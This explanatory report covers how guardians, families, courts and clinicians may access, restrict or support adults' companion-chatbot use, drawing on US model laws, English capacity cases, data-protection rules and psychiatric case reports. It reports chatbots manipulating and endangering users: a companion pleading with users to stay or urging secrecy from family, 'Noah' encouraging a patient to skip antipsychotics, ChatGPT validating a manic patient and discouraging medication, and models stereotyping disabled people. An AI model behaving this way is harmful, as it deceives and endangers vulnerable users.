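A guardian's powers depend on what the judge includes in the order. *Balancing Protection and Autonomy*, by Mars, Marnfeldt and colleagues, describes a worksheet, piloted in 51 American courts, that helps judges decide whether an older person needs a guardian and how far the guardian's powers should go. It covers the person's values, their remaining abilities, less restrictive options, and signs that the proposed guardian might mistreat the person, such as depending on them for money. A judge could use it to let a guardian manage chatbot payments while leaving the conversations private.

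The model law on digital assets also limits access under guardianship. A court may give a conservator, who manages a person's property, access to that person's digital assets after offering the parties a hearing. The company normally must provide the list of communications and other records, but not the content of communications. The conservator may also ask the company to suspend or close the account for good cause. A conservator may therefore find it easier to close someone's companion chatbot account than to read the chats, although many people would mind the closure far more.

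Another model law, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act of 2017, limits a guardian's power to isolate an adult. Maine and Washington were the first states to enact it. A guardian may not restrict the adult's communication with others, including electronic communication and social media, without a specific court order or another recognised protective order. Without such an order, the guardian may restrict contact with a specified person only if it poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm. The restriction may last up to seven business days if that person is a relative or has an existing social relationship with the adult, and up to 60 days otherwise.

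It is unclear whether the rule covers talking to a machine. The wording suggests that it doesn't, because the rule protects interaction "with others" and the exception refers to a person. A guardian could therefore argue that blocking a companion chatbot needs no special permission. But taking away a phone to stop the chatbot also stops calls from friends. Blocking only the app can cause the same problem. Thongbue Wongbandue's chatbot was on Facebook Messenger, so blocking Messenger would also have blocked messages from people.

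There is a reasonable case for protecting chatbot use as well. A housebound woman may talk to a chatbot more than to anyone else, and she might use it to draft a complaint about her guardian. No court seems to have ruled on this. Lawmakers could settle it by adding chatbots to the rule and applying the 60-day exception to them, which would give a guardian time to stop a dangerous conversation and ask a judge what to do next.

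Under the 2017 act, a guardian with the power to read or restrict an adult's chats must normally make the decision the adult would have made if able, an approach called substituted judgment. The guardian decides based on the adult's best interests only if the guardian can't work out what the adult would have chosen, or if that choice would cause unreasonable harm.

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia kept a locked diary all her life and once stopped speaking to a sister who had read it. Substituted judgment (deciding as she would have) gives her family a strong reason not to read her chats, even if the chats might help them choose activities for her. But if money is disappearing from her account and nobody can find out why, the possible harm may justify looking at her recent chats about money.

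A harder case is a man who always despised computers but now, with dementia, enjoys talking to a chatbot every afternoon. He would probably have refused it before his illness. The 2017 act requires a guardian to consider current preferences as well as earlier ones, which seems right here because he would otherwise spend the afternoon alone.

### The English test for using the internet

The Court of Protection makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack the mental capacity to make them. None of its published rulings seems to concern a chatbot, but it has often considered whether an adult has the capacity to make decisions about using the internet.

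The leading cases are *Re A* and *Re B*, from February 2019. A was a young man with a learning disability (the usual British term for an intellectual disability). He had sent intimate pictures of himself to men he didn't know and had compulsively searched for extreme pornography. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mental capacity for social media and the internet* (2019) describes B as a woman in her thirties with a learning disability and epilepsy who spent much of her time at home watching television. A man known as Mr C sent her continual messages, mostly on WhatsApp.

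The judge, Mr Justice Cobb, treated internet use as a separate decision from care or contact with other people. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Re A*, he worried that combining them could wrongly reduce disabled people's autonomy in an area that matters greatly to them. He listed six pieces of information that a person must be able to understand, retain, and use or weigh. Mental Health Law Online's *Re A* reproduces the list, which the table paraphrases and applies to chatbots.

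| What the person must understand | What this could mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| What they share online may reach strangers without their knowing or being able to stop it | The company keeps the chats, and its staff, the police or a future owner of the company may see them |
| Privacy settings can limit what they share | They can use temporary chats or keep their chats out of training data |
| Rude or offensive material may upset other people | This matters mainly if they send other people what the chatbot produces |
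| People online may lie about who they are, and a "friend" may not be friendly | The friend may be software, even if it claims to be human |
| Strangers online may exploit or harm them | A chatbot may give harmful advice, and a scammer may be running it |
| Looking at or sharing extremely offensive material may be a crime | Asking a chatbot to create illegal images may also be a crime |

The person needs to know only that the privacy settings exist, not how they work, and may have help deciding whether to use them. The father with early dementia would probably pass this test, because he could be badly mistaken about his neighbours and still understand that OpenAI stores what he types.

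The judge considered adding to the test that internet use can be addictive or psychologically harmful. He decided against it because many people with capacity don't think about this risk or don't care about it. His decision sensibly protects disabled people from being held to a higher standard than everyone else, but it also means the test leaves out the risk of AI-associated delusions.

The list wasn't written for software that can pass for a person, so a court could add that a chatbot is a machine and can sound certain about things that are false. The Court of Appeal left some room for this later in 2019, when it held in B's case that judges should adapt a similar list, about where to live, to the facts of each case. But a court should be careful not to add much more, because plenty of people with capacity couldn't explain how a chatbot works, and someone with capacity can still believe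 its false claims. Wongbandue asked Billie several times whether it was real, so he understood that the question mattered.

The court found that A lacked capacity to decide about internet use, and that B also lacked it for the time being, pending help to gain it. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Re A*, A's care plan provided for supervised, time-limited use of an iPad and daily checks of his phone, to which he had agreed.

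### What later judges did with the test

Daily checks didn't work for AA, a 20-year-old man with autism and an attachment disorder. In *Re AA*, Keehan (2021) describes how AA sent a naked photograph to a man he met online, but blocked the man when he asked for more explicit material. A psychiatrist thought AA still lacked capacity because he couldn't apply what he learned from one danger to another. Keehan disagreed because AA had gone months without putting himself at risk online.

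Keehan would have stopped the checks even if AA had lacked capacity. The checks revealed very little because of the settings on AA's devices, and they distressed him or at least made him uneasy. Staff could still look at the devices if AA wanted their support. A family planning to read someone's chats could also learn very little if the person uses temporary chats.

The case of a 31-year-old woman who chose to be called Stitch shows why knowing the risks isn't always enough. She had a mild intellectual disability and a strong need for validation. In June 2023, after she had received years of support and education, the court found that she could make most of her own decisions, including about the internet. That summer she put herself at significant risk online and could focus on little else.

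In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor*, Cobb (2025) found that a woman now lacked capacity to decide about internet and social media use. She could sometimes explain the risks, but her need for a relationship and fear of rejection overwhelmed her when she had to weigh those risks. Compulsion isn't among the things a person must understand to have capacity, but it can still matter if it stops them from using what they know. The same could be true of someone who can explain that a companion chatbot is software but can't act on that knowledge when it sends messages pleading with them to stay.

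Even so, Cobb didn't want Stitch to lose the whole internet. She enjoyed websites about decorating and holidays, and he ordered a new support plan, with input from her, that would let her use harmless sites safely. A court could do the same with chatbots by blocking romantic companions but allowing an assistant that helps with recipes. This would be harder than separating harmful websites from harmless ones, because a general assistant can switch from recipes to romance in the same conversation.

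### Who may act for the person in England and Wales

In *XY, Re*, Hilder (2026) held in March that becoming a deputy does not give relatives a parent's authority, although families sometimes assume it does. The case concerned XY, a 29-year-old man with autism and a mild or borderline learning disability who had posted racist comments online and given his full name and address to strangers. Several assessments had found that he lacked capacity to decide about internet use. In May 2024 his mental health coordinator removed all the restrictions on his devices without consulting his family.

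His parents and brothers were his welfare deputies, with power to decide whether he took part in particular "leisure or social activities". They argued that this included going online. Hilder held that welfare deputies have only the powers that the court's order gives them, and that since *Re A*, internet use has been a separate matter. The family's original application had barely mentioned internet use, and the mother's six-page statement contained half a sentence about it.

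Hilder also refused to add the power. By then the family, the local authority and the health services had agreed on a plan to manage XY's internet use, and she thought it would work better because they had made it together. XY's mother had long asked for restrictions, and Hilder acknowledged that the mother might be entitled to say "I told you so". The ruling protects adults whose deputies are less careful than XY's. A relative who wants authority over chatbots should ask for it explicitly and explain why it is needed.

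Many families don't need a deputy. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects a person who carries out an act of care as if the adult had consented, provided the person takes reasonable steps to check that the adult lacks capacity and reasonably believes the act is in the adult's best interests. They must also consider less restrictive options. Once the father could no longer decide about his own savings or who read his chats, section 5 might protect his daughter if she looked through his recent conversations to find out where his money had gone. It wouldn't protect her if she read them out of curiosity, or oblige OpenAI to help her.

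In England, the daughter has to decide in her father's best interests, which means considering his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, not just what she thinks is safest. She also has to consult other people who care for him. Her decision will often be close to the one she would reach by substituted judgment, but his likely choice is one factor rather than the starting rule.

The Court of Protection may help a relative who can't get information she needs. *Pleading for information about mum's care* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) describes a daughter who asked the court in October 2026 for authority to get information about her mother from social services, her GP, a hospital and a care home. She said she couldn't yet make a fully informed decision, and the court appointed an interim welfare deputy. A judge could conceivably give similar authority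 over chatbot records, though a company based abroad might resist.

### Data protection in the UK and EU

People in the UK and EU have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would normally include their chats. The company has to comply unless an exemption applies, and it usually has a month to respond. This puts the father in a stronger position than an American user who can only consent to disclosure.

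He can authorise his daughter to make the request. If he lacks capacity, under the British regulator's guidance an attorney with authority over his property and affairs can normally make it for him. Some changes to the British rules on these requests took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Lexis+.

The right belongs to him, however, and her worry doesn't give it to her. She might ask for data about herself, since he probably mentions her, but the company would have to protect his privacy too and would struggle to confirm that she was the daughter he mentioned.

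Data protection law generally doesn't apply to what people do in a purely personal or household capacity, so it would do little to stop a relative from reading an adult's chats at home. A care home that monitors residents' chats does have to follow it, so the home would need a lawful reason and should collect no more than it needs.

The law also makes it harder for a company to warn a family without consent. Chats about suicide or illness usually contain health data, which the law gives extra protection. One exception allows a company to use such data to protect someone's life, but only if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A suicidal man who has capacity and has refused to name a contact doesn't fit that exception well. A company can avoid this problem by asking users for consent in advance.

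### After the user dies

Under the American model law on digital assets, an executor can normally get a list of a dead person's communications, but can get their content only if the person consented in a will or another record, or if a court orders its release. Austin Gordon left notes asking his family and friends to read his ChatGPT history, which might have helped his estate get the chats from OpenAI. Sophie Rottenberg doesn't seem to have left such permission, and her parents learned of her chats through her laptop.

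Federal law may be less of an obstacle than companies suggest. In 2017, Massachusetts's highest court held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the release of his Yahoo emails. It also held that, with that consent, the Stored Communications Act allowed Yahoo to release them but didn't require it to.

No published ruling seems to have ordered OpenAI to give a dead user's chats to the user's own estate. The best-known dispute involves the estate of a victim, Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), her estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history of his chats. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft* adds that OpenAI allegedly relied on a confidentiality agreement, and that Ars Technica found no clear company policy on data after death. The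 model law wouldn't help Adams's estate much, because the account belonged to her son.

A court can also order the release of chats in a lawsuit. In December 2026, a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge killer's ChatGPT conversations in lawsuits against OpenAI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs were victims' families and the province of British Columbia. Lee (2026) writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that OpenAI had asked to keep the chats sealed, citing the Stored Communications Act and a police investigation, among other reasons. The order doesn't give families a general right to read a relative's chats, but it shows that a family suing over a death may get answers only if strangers can read the chats too.

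Chats used to prepare a lawsuit may remain protected. *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (The Law Reporters, June 2026) describes a New York judge's decision to block a private litigant's demand for someone's ChatGPT records, which the judge treated as legal research and preparation for a lawsuit. That reasoning could protect a father's chats about a case he is preparing against his son, but not his chats about being lonely.

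UK data protection law covers only living people, so it offers heirs little. The EU's main data protection law also excludes the dead, but member states can make their own rules. Inheritance law may help. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to give a couple access to the account of their 15-year-old daughter, who had died after being hit by a train. They wanted to know whether she had killed herself. The court held that her contract with Facebook had passed to them as her heirs. In 2020 it ruled that a PDF of more than 14,000 pages wasn't enough and that they must be able to use the account itself, though not to post from it.

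Facebook had objected that this would expose her friends' messages. That argument would be weaker for a chatbot company, because no other person wrote the replies. But users do discuss other people, and a dead woman's chats might reveal what a living friend had told her in confidence.

It would be much better to ask users while they are alive. According to the personal blog veda.ng, Google lets people choose to share their Gmail with someone later, and Microsoft lets them name a contact for their OneDrive files, but OpenAI offers no such choice. Under the American model law, such a setting would take priority over a will if the user could change it at any time. OpenAI could let each adult name someone to receive their chats, or ask the company to delete them. Gordon would presumably have chosen to share his. Sophie Rottenberg might have chosen deletion, in which case her parents might never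 have learned about Harry.

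## How can an adult get help deciding without losing the decision?

Supported decision-making leaves the decision with the adult, who chooses people to help her make it. Most people do something like this when they ask a friend to look over a lease. A guardian or deputy instead decides for the adult, and even a kind one may read chats she would rather keep private. Several countries and American states have written supported decision-making into law for disabled adults, and it could also cover decisions about chatbot use.

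### Article 12 and the states that disagree

Much of the legal force of supported decision-making comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which took effect in 2008. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and requires states to provide the support they may need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that others must recognise, such as signing a contract. It is distinct from decision-making capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions.

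Most legal systems let a court remove some of a person's legal capacity when they lack enough mental capacity. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention of the same name, rejected this completely in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It objects even to the English approach, which tests whether a person can understand and weigh a particular decision. It argues that such tests discriminate against disabled people and assume an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. It wants states to abolish guardianship, not just offer supported decision-making alongside it. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the Committee says others should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, not their best interests.

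The argument that capacity tests discriminate is strong for chatbots, because nobody tests the capacity of a healthy man who talks to one for six hours a day. The argument that assessors can't reliably judge what is going on in someone's mind is weaker, because working out a person's will and preferences requires the same kind of judgment.

The Committee originally listed three features of substitute decision-making, joined by "and": the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. Its *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or". This affects how the American model guardianship law of 2017 is classified. Under that law, a guardian normally makes the decision the adult would have made. A state could argue from the original wording that this wasn't substitute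 decision-making, but the corrected wording clearly covers it because the adult still loses the legal power to decide.

General comments aren't binding, and many countries disagree with this one. When Australia and Canada ratified the Convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. In 2023 the Committee complained that Germany's reformed guardianship law still allowed some substitute decision-making, according to the International Disability Alliance. In 2025 it expressed concern about the large numbers of disabled people under guardianship in Finland (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Spain moved closer to the Committee's position when it reformed its civil legislation in 2021, a change that *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory* describes as part of the shift towards supported decision-making. The United States has signed the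 Convention but not ratified it, so the American statutes rest on state law alone.

### What a supporter may do in Texas and California

Texas was the first American state to pass such a statute, the *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015). California's law took effect in 2023, and the lawyer Ellen Cookman reprints it in *Supported Decision Making* with model agreements from several places.

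| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Disabled adults whom the state doesn't consider incapacitated | Adults with any disability, including dementia and psychiatric disability |
| What a supporter may do | Explain options and consequences, help get relevant information, help communicate decisions | Much the same, and help make sure others honour the decision |
| What a supporter may not do | Make the decision, or act out of self-interest | Make the decision, sign for the adult, coerce her, or take part where the supporter has a financial or other tangible stake |
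| Information | Only what is relevant to a decision the agreement covers | Only what is reasonably related to the help the adult asked for |
| Witnesses | Two people aged 14 or over, or a notary | Two disinterested adults, or a notary |
| How it ends | Either side ends it, its term runs out, the authorities find abuse, or a guardian takes office | The adult or all the supporters end it, its terms end it, the adult dies, or no supporter is still eligible |

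Texas and California laws differ in which decisions they plainly cover. The form in the Texas statute lists food, clothing and shelter, physical health, and money, though people may add other subjects. The California Legislature's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 21001* defines a "life decision" as any decision that affects the adult, including social, sexual and religious ones. That definition easily covers decisions about a relationship with a companion chatbot.

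In California, the adult can end the agreement by saying so, or by tearing up or burning the paper. She can also act without her supporter whenever she likes, and a court can't treat her signing of the agreement as evidence that she lacks capacity. In Texas, the agreement ends automatically if her family obtains guardianship, and so do any privacy promises in it.

California also disqualifies a supporter whom the adult has accused of abuse under the state's elder abuse law, even if nobody has proved it. An adult could lose a good supporter after a false accusation, but otherwise she would be relying on the person she has accused while somebody investigates.

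These laws are largely untested. The National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making's *California* page lists no state case law that specifically recognises supported decision-making.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence that supported decision-making agreements improve people's lives is thin. The Human Services Research Institute (HSRI) followed eight adults over two years in a pilot in western Massachusetts. Seven adults with a range of disabilities adopted supported decision-making in the first year, according to HSRI's *New Report* (2015). Even if all eight had done well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. Pell and Mulkern prepared the second-year report, *Supported Decision Making Pilot* (2016), for the two organisations running the pilot.

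Australia's NSW FACS *Supported Decision Making Pilot evaluation* (2015) looked mainly at how participants experienced the process, including whether they made decisions in new areas of life, how confident they felt, and whether they thought they made good decisions. These are sensible questions, but someone whose supporter steers her skilfully might also feel confident and report making more decisions.

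New York, where a pilot of supported decision making (SDM) began in 2016, has already committed itself to the method. WAMC's *AIM Services will lead supported decision making in New York* (2026) quotes a man named Joiner, who values being able "to have relationships without somebody telling me I can't". The programme's evaluation partner writes in Brookdale's *Demonstration Projects & Evaluation* that its work "isn't about proving that SDM works", and it concentrates on bringing the method into schools and service agencies. That is useful if the method works, but it leaves open whether it does.

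More research covers everyday decisions. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers on how adults with intellectual disabilities and the people who support them experience such decisions, what techniques they use, and what gets in the way. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) looked for evidence on outcomes, but for decisions about psychiatric treatment, which patients usually make with a clinician. None of this research tests an agreement about a chatbot.

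The case for trying an agreement therefore rests mostly on principle and on how easy it is to start and end. It takes an afternoon to write and the adult can end it with a sentence, so it needs less evidence to justify it than a guardianship does.

### How people with intellectual disabilities use chatbots

Research on this group mostly concerns voice assistants or the internet in general. For *I Can Do It*, researchers gave Google and Amazon smart displays to 17 Australian adults with intellectual disabilities and interviewed them before, during and after eight weeks of use, with four support workers taking part as "coaches". Most earlier studies had instead set participants short, structured tasks. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a longer case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome.

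Research on newer chatbots tends to be about school or jobs. *Leveraging AI Chatbots to Empower Students with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* (2026), for example, tests a customised ChatGPT guide that teaches students to use Microsoft Teams. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* reviews research on disabled people's use of generative AI, and the specific groups it names are neurodivergent, blind and deaf people. No study appears to have asked people with intellectual disabilities which of their companion chats they would show to someone else.

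There are some hints about the help they want. Six Dutch adults aged 19 to 31 with mild intellectual disabilities, interviewed for *Online connectedness*, valued their online contacts but still found offline ones essential. They described online safety as something they kept learning, which a single safety talk or a permanent block would not support well. *An Exploratory Study of Internet Use and Safety Concerns* (2025) surveyed 17 adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities and 21 family caregivers about their difficulties and support needs, to redesign a safety programme. It is wise to ask both groups because carers can be the ones who keep people off the internet. In Britain, people with learning disabilities can also learn from each other through the peer-led training described in VODG's *Active Prospects Launches AI Resources and Training for People with Learning Disabilities*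 (2026).

Pennsylvania ODP's *AI Companions*, guidance from the state's developmental disability office, warns that people with intellectual disabilities may trust a companion chatbot too much, miss its mistakes or become dependent on it. It advises caregivers to use the chatbot with the person and discuss how to use it safely, and it doesn't recommend secretly reading the person's chats.

A chatbot cannot be the supporter in Texas or California, where a supporter has to be an adult. A company that earns money from a subscription also has a stake in whether the user cancels it. But a chatbot could still help by putting a privacy policy into simpler words, and *Transforming Perceptions* argues that generative AI can be a "cognitive partner" for people with cognitive disabilities, including when they make decisions.

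AI models can also be biased. Researchers asked five leading AI models to write stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities, and the models consistently portrayed those with disabilities as childlike and needing supervision, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026). A woman who asked such a model whether to share her password with her sister might get an answer shaped by the same stereotype.

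### An agreement between two sisters

Suppose Denise, who is 34 and has an intellectual disability, lives in her own flat in California. She pays $15 a month for an app where she talks to a character called Marco. Her sister Carol visits on Sundays and worries about the app. Their agreement might read as follows.

> My name is Denise. I talk to Marco on my phone. Marco is a computer program. Carol helps me make choices about the app. She does not choose for me. I will show Carol messages that ask me to pay for something, messages about my medicine, plans to meet a person, and anything I don't understand. We look at them on Sundays after lunch. I hold the phone. Carol asks what I think before she tells me what she thinks. I can say "not this week". I will call Carol before I spend more than $20, before I give anyone my address, and if Marco tells me to keep a secret from my family. If I want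 to hurt myself, I will call Carol or 988. What I say about love, my body and my family, including Carol, stays private. Carol does not have my password. She does not tell Mum what she sees unless I say yes. Every month, Teresa from my art class looks at what I spend on the app. Every three months, an advocate talks to me without Carol. I can stop this any time by telling Carol. Carol can stop too, by telling me. We will read this again in six months.

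To satisfy California's statute, the sisters would also have to add a few formal parts, such as Carol's confirmation that she is eligible and information about how Denise can report abuse. The law allows pictures and audio or video recordings alongside the written version, and these would probably help Denise more than the legal wording. It recommends a review every two years, but an app can change a lot in that time.

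If Carol paid for the subscription, she would arguably have a financial stake in whether Denise cancelled it, and would have to stay out of that decision. The sisters should also think about who would support Denise after Carol. Most families of disabled people will recognise the question in the title of *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* (2026), a study of how parents see technology in their disabled children's independent lives. The Massachusetts form that Cookman reprints lets people name several supporters, who can act together or step in when another is unavailable.

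If Carol held the password instead, she could read everything, including what Denise says about her, and catch things Denise wouldn't think to show her. For instance, Marco might tell Denise every few days that Carol is jealous of them, and Denise might believe it and keep it to herself. Under the agreement, this would probably go unnoticed unless Marco asked for secrecy or the advocate heard about it.

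This is an advantage of the password, but to get it Carol would have to read more than 1,000 messages a week if Denise and Marco exchange 150 a day. Denise could also open a second account, as some of the Koreans who shared chatbot accounts did. And she would get less practice at spotting bad requests for money than she would with the agreement. Under the agreement, she might show Carol three odd messages in March and recognise the fourth by herself.

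Giving Carol the password seems better only if Denise often fails to recognise serious danger even with help. In that case, the sisters could start by having Denise share more, such as all her messages about money and meetings, before Carol asks for access to everything.

### Can Carol steer her, and would Denise say no?

Carol dislikes Marco, and she may sigh every time Denise picks up the phone. The sighs might be enough to make Denise give up the app, but they would hardly count as undue influence, which the Committee defines as support that shows signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Most of the adult children in Berridge and Wetle's study thought they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, and Denise may be easier to persuade than those mothers.

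An adult's control over a decision depends partly on how the caregiver helps. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) studied how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with security and privacy notices. Participants could bring a support person, but the researchers directed their questions only to the participants. They let each participant act first, and asked "What do you think?" or gave a hint if the participant hesitated. They also nodded and smiled for reassurance. Carol should do this sparingly, because Denise might take a nod to mean that she has found the right answer.

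Someone outside the relationship can also help. In the American Civil Liberties Union's model agreement, also in Cookman's collection, anyone who wants support with money must name a monitor who isn't a supporter. The monitor reviews the financial records every month, asks the supporters to explain anything suspicious, and reports continuing concerns to Adult Protective Services. This works well for payments, but extending it to the chats would be a mistake because it would give Denise a second reader. An advocate who meets her alone can ask whether she still wants the Sunday sessions without reading her chats.

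If Carol were removed, Marco would still influence Denise. Pennsylvania's guidance points out that companies design companion chatbots to agree with their users. Marco is also available every night, while Carol comes once a week. A supporter's opinion may be a useful counterweight, as long as Denise can ignore it.

Denise may also agree to the whole arrangement just to please her sister. Some people with intellectual disabilities tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions whatever is asked, so "Is it OK if I look at this?" is a poor way to ask for consent. "Which of these do you want to show me?" is better, especially if "none" is one of the choices. The advocate could ask again a week later, in different words and without Carol there. If Denise has never said "not this week" in six months, she may be happy with the arrangement, or she may not believe she is allowed to refuse. Carol could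 find out by cancelling a session and seeing whether Denise asks for it back.

### When an agreement isn't enough

Denise's promise to call Carol may not help much at two in the morning, when she might be too distressed to remember it or might not want anyone to stop her. She may know the rule and still be unable to follow it, as the English court found with Stitch.

An agreement can reduce this problem by including an automatic alert, if the app offers one, and Denise can choose who receives it while she is calm. An advance statement may work better for people whose illness comes in episodes. But some crises will still happen without a plan. The Committee wants others to respect a disabled person's decisions "at all times, including in crisis situations". This is very hard to accept when the decision is to die tonight and the person might be glad next week that somebody intervened. Most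 people would want a friend to call an ambulance for a suicidal neighbour who had no disability, so doing the same for Denise doesn't single her out because of her disability.

Other adults can't take part in the way Denise does, or can't take part at all. A man with a profound intellectual disability may not use words or understand what a supporter is. Texas leaves out adults it considers incapacitated, but the Committee insists that supported decision-making must be available to everyone, however much support they need and however unusual their way of communicating. In practice, people who know the man well would watch what he enjoys and avoids, and act on their best interpretation of what he wants.

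That is a good way to treat him, and much better than deciding what is good for people like him in general, but it is less clear that the decision is still his. Someone else has to pick the interpreters, who then have to choose between readings of his behaviour. If he smiles at a talking tablet and then pushes it away, one brother may conclude that he is bored and another that the voice frightens him. It would be more honest to admit that the brothers are deciding, and to protect him accordingly, such as by giving outsiders a right to challenge them. The Committee wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who doesn't follow the person's wishes.

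This affects few users of companion chatbots, because someone who types long messages to Marco can usually also say something about who should read them.

### Settings that Denise would need

Denise and Carol can do most of this sitting together with one phone. If Carol moved to another city, they would need app settings that no well-known chatbot seems to offer adults.

| What the agreement needs | The closest thing in December 2026 | What is missing |
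|---|---|---|
| Sharing only some topics | ChatGPT users can share a link to one conversation | A way to pick out the messages about money from a long chat |
| Looking together from a distance | Giving Carol the password | A session that Denise opens, in which Carol can only read, and which closes by itself |
| A call before a large payment | Spending limits on a bank card | A pause in which the app asks whether Denise wants to call Carol first |
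| Alerts that Denise chooses | Trusted Contact, for suicide risk only | Alerts for things like a plan to meet someone |
| Keeping some chats private | Temporary chats | A lock on saved chats that also works during a shared session |
| Remembering who can see what | Meta shows teenagers the topics their parents see | A regular spoken or picture reminder for adults |

The payment pause and the reminder look easiest to build, since neither requires software to judge what a conversation means. Sorting chats by topic is riskier, because the software might file a message about a boyfriend who needed money under "money" and show Carol what Denise had wanted to keep private. The app could avoid this by letting Denise review the selected messages and remove some before Carol sees them.

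Denise may also need help dealing with the chatbot company, for example to dispute a charge. California's law entitles her to have a supporter take part in meetings and written communications, and a third party may refuse only if it reasonably suspects abuse or something similar. The law names banks and healthcare providers as examples, but the wording seems broad enough to include a chatbot company's support staff. Support staff could start by letting Denise add Carol to an email thread without asking for proof of guardianship.

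## What can clinicians do, and can patients agree to oversight in advance?

Most people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey were already seeing a therapist or taking psychiatric medication, so a clinician could have asked them what they told a chatbot. A clinician is less likely than a parent to panic at the answer. But appointments are short, and the law limits what a clinician may tell the family.

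### What should a clinician ask?

Clinicians don't seem to ask about chatbots often. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In notes from December 2022 to April 2026, they found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. OpenAI's figure for its own users was 0.07% in a single week. The two figures measure different things, but psychiatric patients are unlikely to be at lower risk than the general public. Many clinicians probably didn't ask about chatbot use, or didn't write down the answer.

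Bergson and colleagues think routine questions about chatbot use are warranted. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) agree in *Delusions by design?*, and *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes a list of questions called a "technological history". These recommendations aren't entirely independent, since the London psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin co-wrote the last two papers.

The list covers which chatbots the patient uses, whether by text or voice, and for how long, especially at night. The clinician also asks whether the patient has named the chatbot, thinks it is sentient or feels romantically attached to it. The remaining questions are whether its replies have changed any important belief or decision, and what happens when the patient goes without it.

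Karthik Sarma, a trainee psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is developing a questionnaire about chatbot use. According to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, some questions come from screening for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether the person has tried and failed to stop. Others ask whether the person can still complete tasks without a chatbot, prefers it to family and friends, or believes it over human experts. Sarma says that no single factor is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be.

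A clinician with time for only one question should probably ask whether the chatbot has given any advice about medication. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. His parents reported that he was increasingly secretive. A peer-support worker then learned that he spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Without the peer-support worker's discovery, his doctors might have concluded that the drug didn't work.

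The patient agreed to switch to long-acting injections. He and the team also wrote a safety plan, under which he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for brief supervised tasks. His delusions weakened over about three months, though the injections may explain most of that. Deleting chat history destroys evidence that might help doctors later, so patients may want to save a copy first.

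### Reading the logs together

Some patients show their doctors the chats themselves. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose partner and friend brought him to an English emergency department. He had taken large amounts of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. His partner described long, intense conversations with ChatGPT that seemed to reinforce his beliefs. He refused an antipsychotic, partly because of advice from a chatbot.

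The transcript he gave the doctors confirmed much of this. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding…". It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic. But it also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, which his partner's account didn't mention. The doctors saw only one of his ChatGPT conversations, so they couldn't rule out that he had asked it in another to be supportive. They thought the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness.

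Few clinicians could read a patient's entire chat log. Sophie Rottenberg's ran to nearly 1,800 pages, which would take about 60 hours to read at two minutes a page. It would be more practical to start with the days before the patient's sleep or behaviour changed, and let the patient choose some of the passages. The young man's team told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, and avoided arguing about whether Noah was right.

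A clinician should also be careful about copying chats into the medical record, where other staff, and sometimes a guardian or a court, may see them later. A two-line summary is usually enough.

### The woman who looked for her brother

The best-known American case shows that chat logs can add to a diagnosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who took a prescribed stimulant and had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis or mania. After missing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

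By the time she reached a psychiatric hospital, she was agitated and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Psychiatrists often see delusions about technology. On those facts alone, ChatGPT might have been only the subject of her delusions, as a television is for someone who thinks the newsreader is sending them messages.

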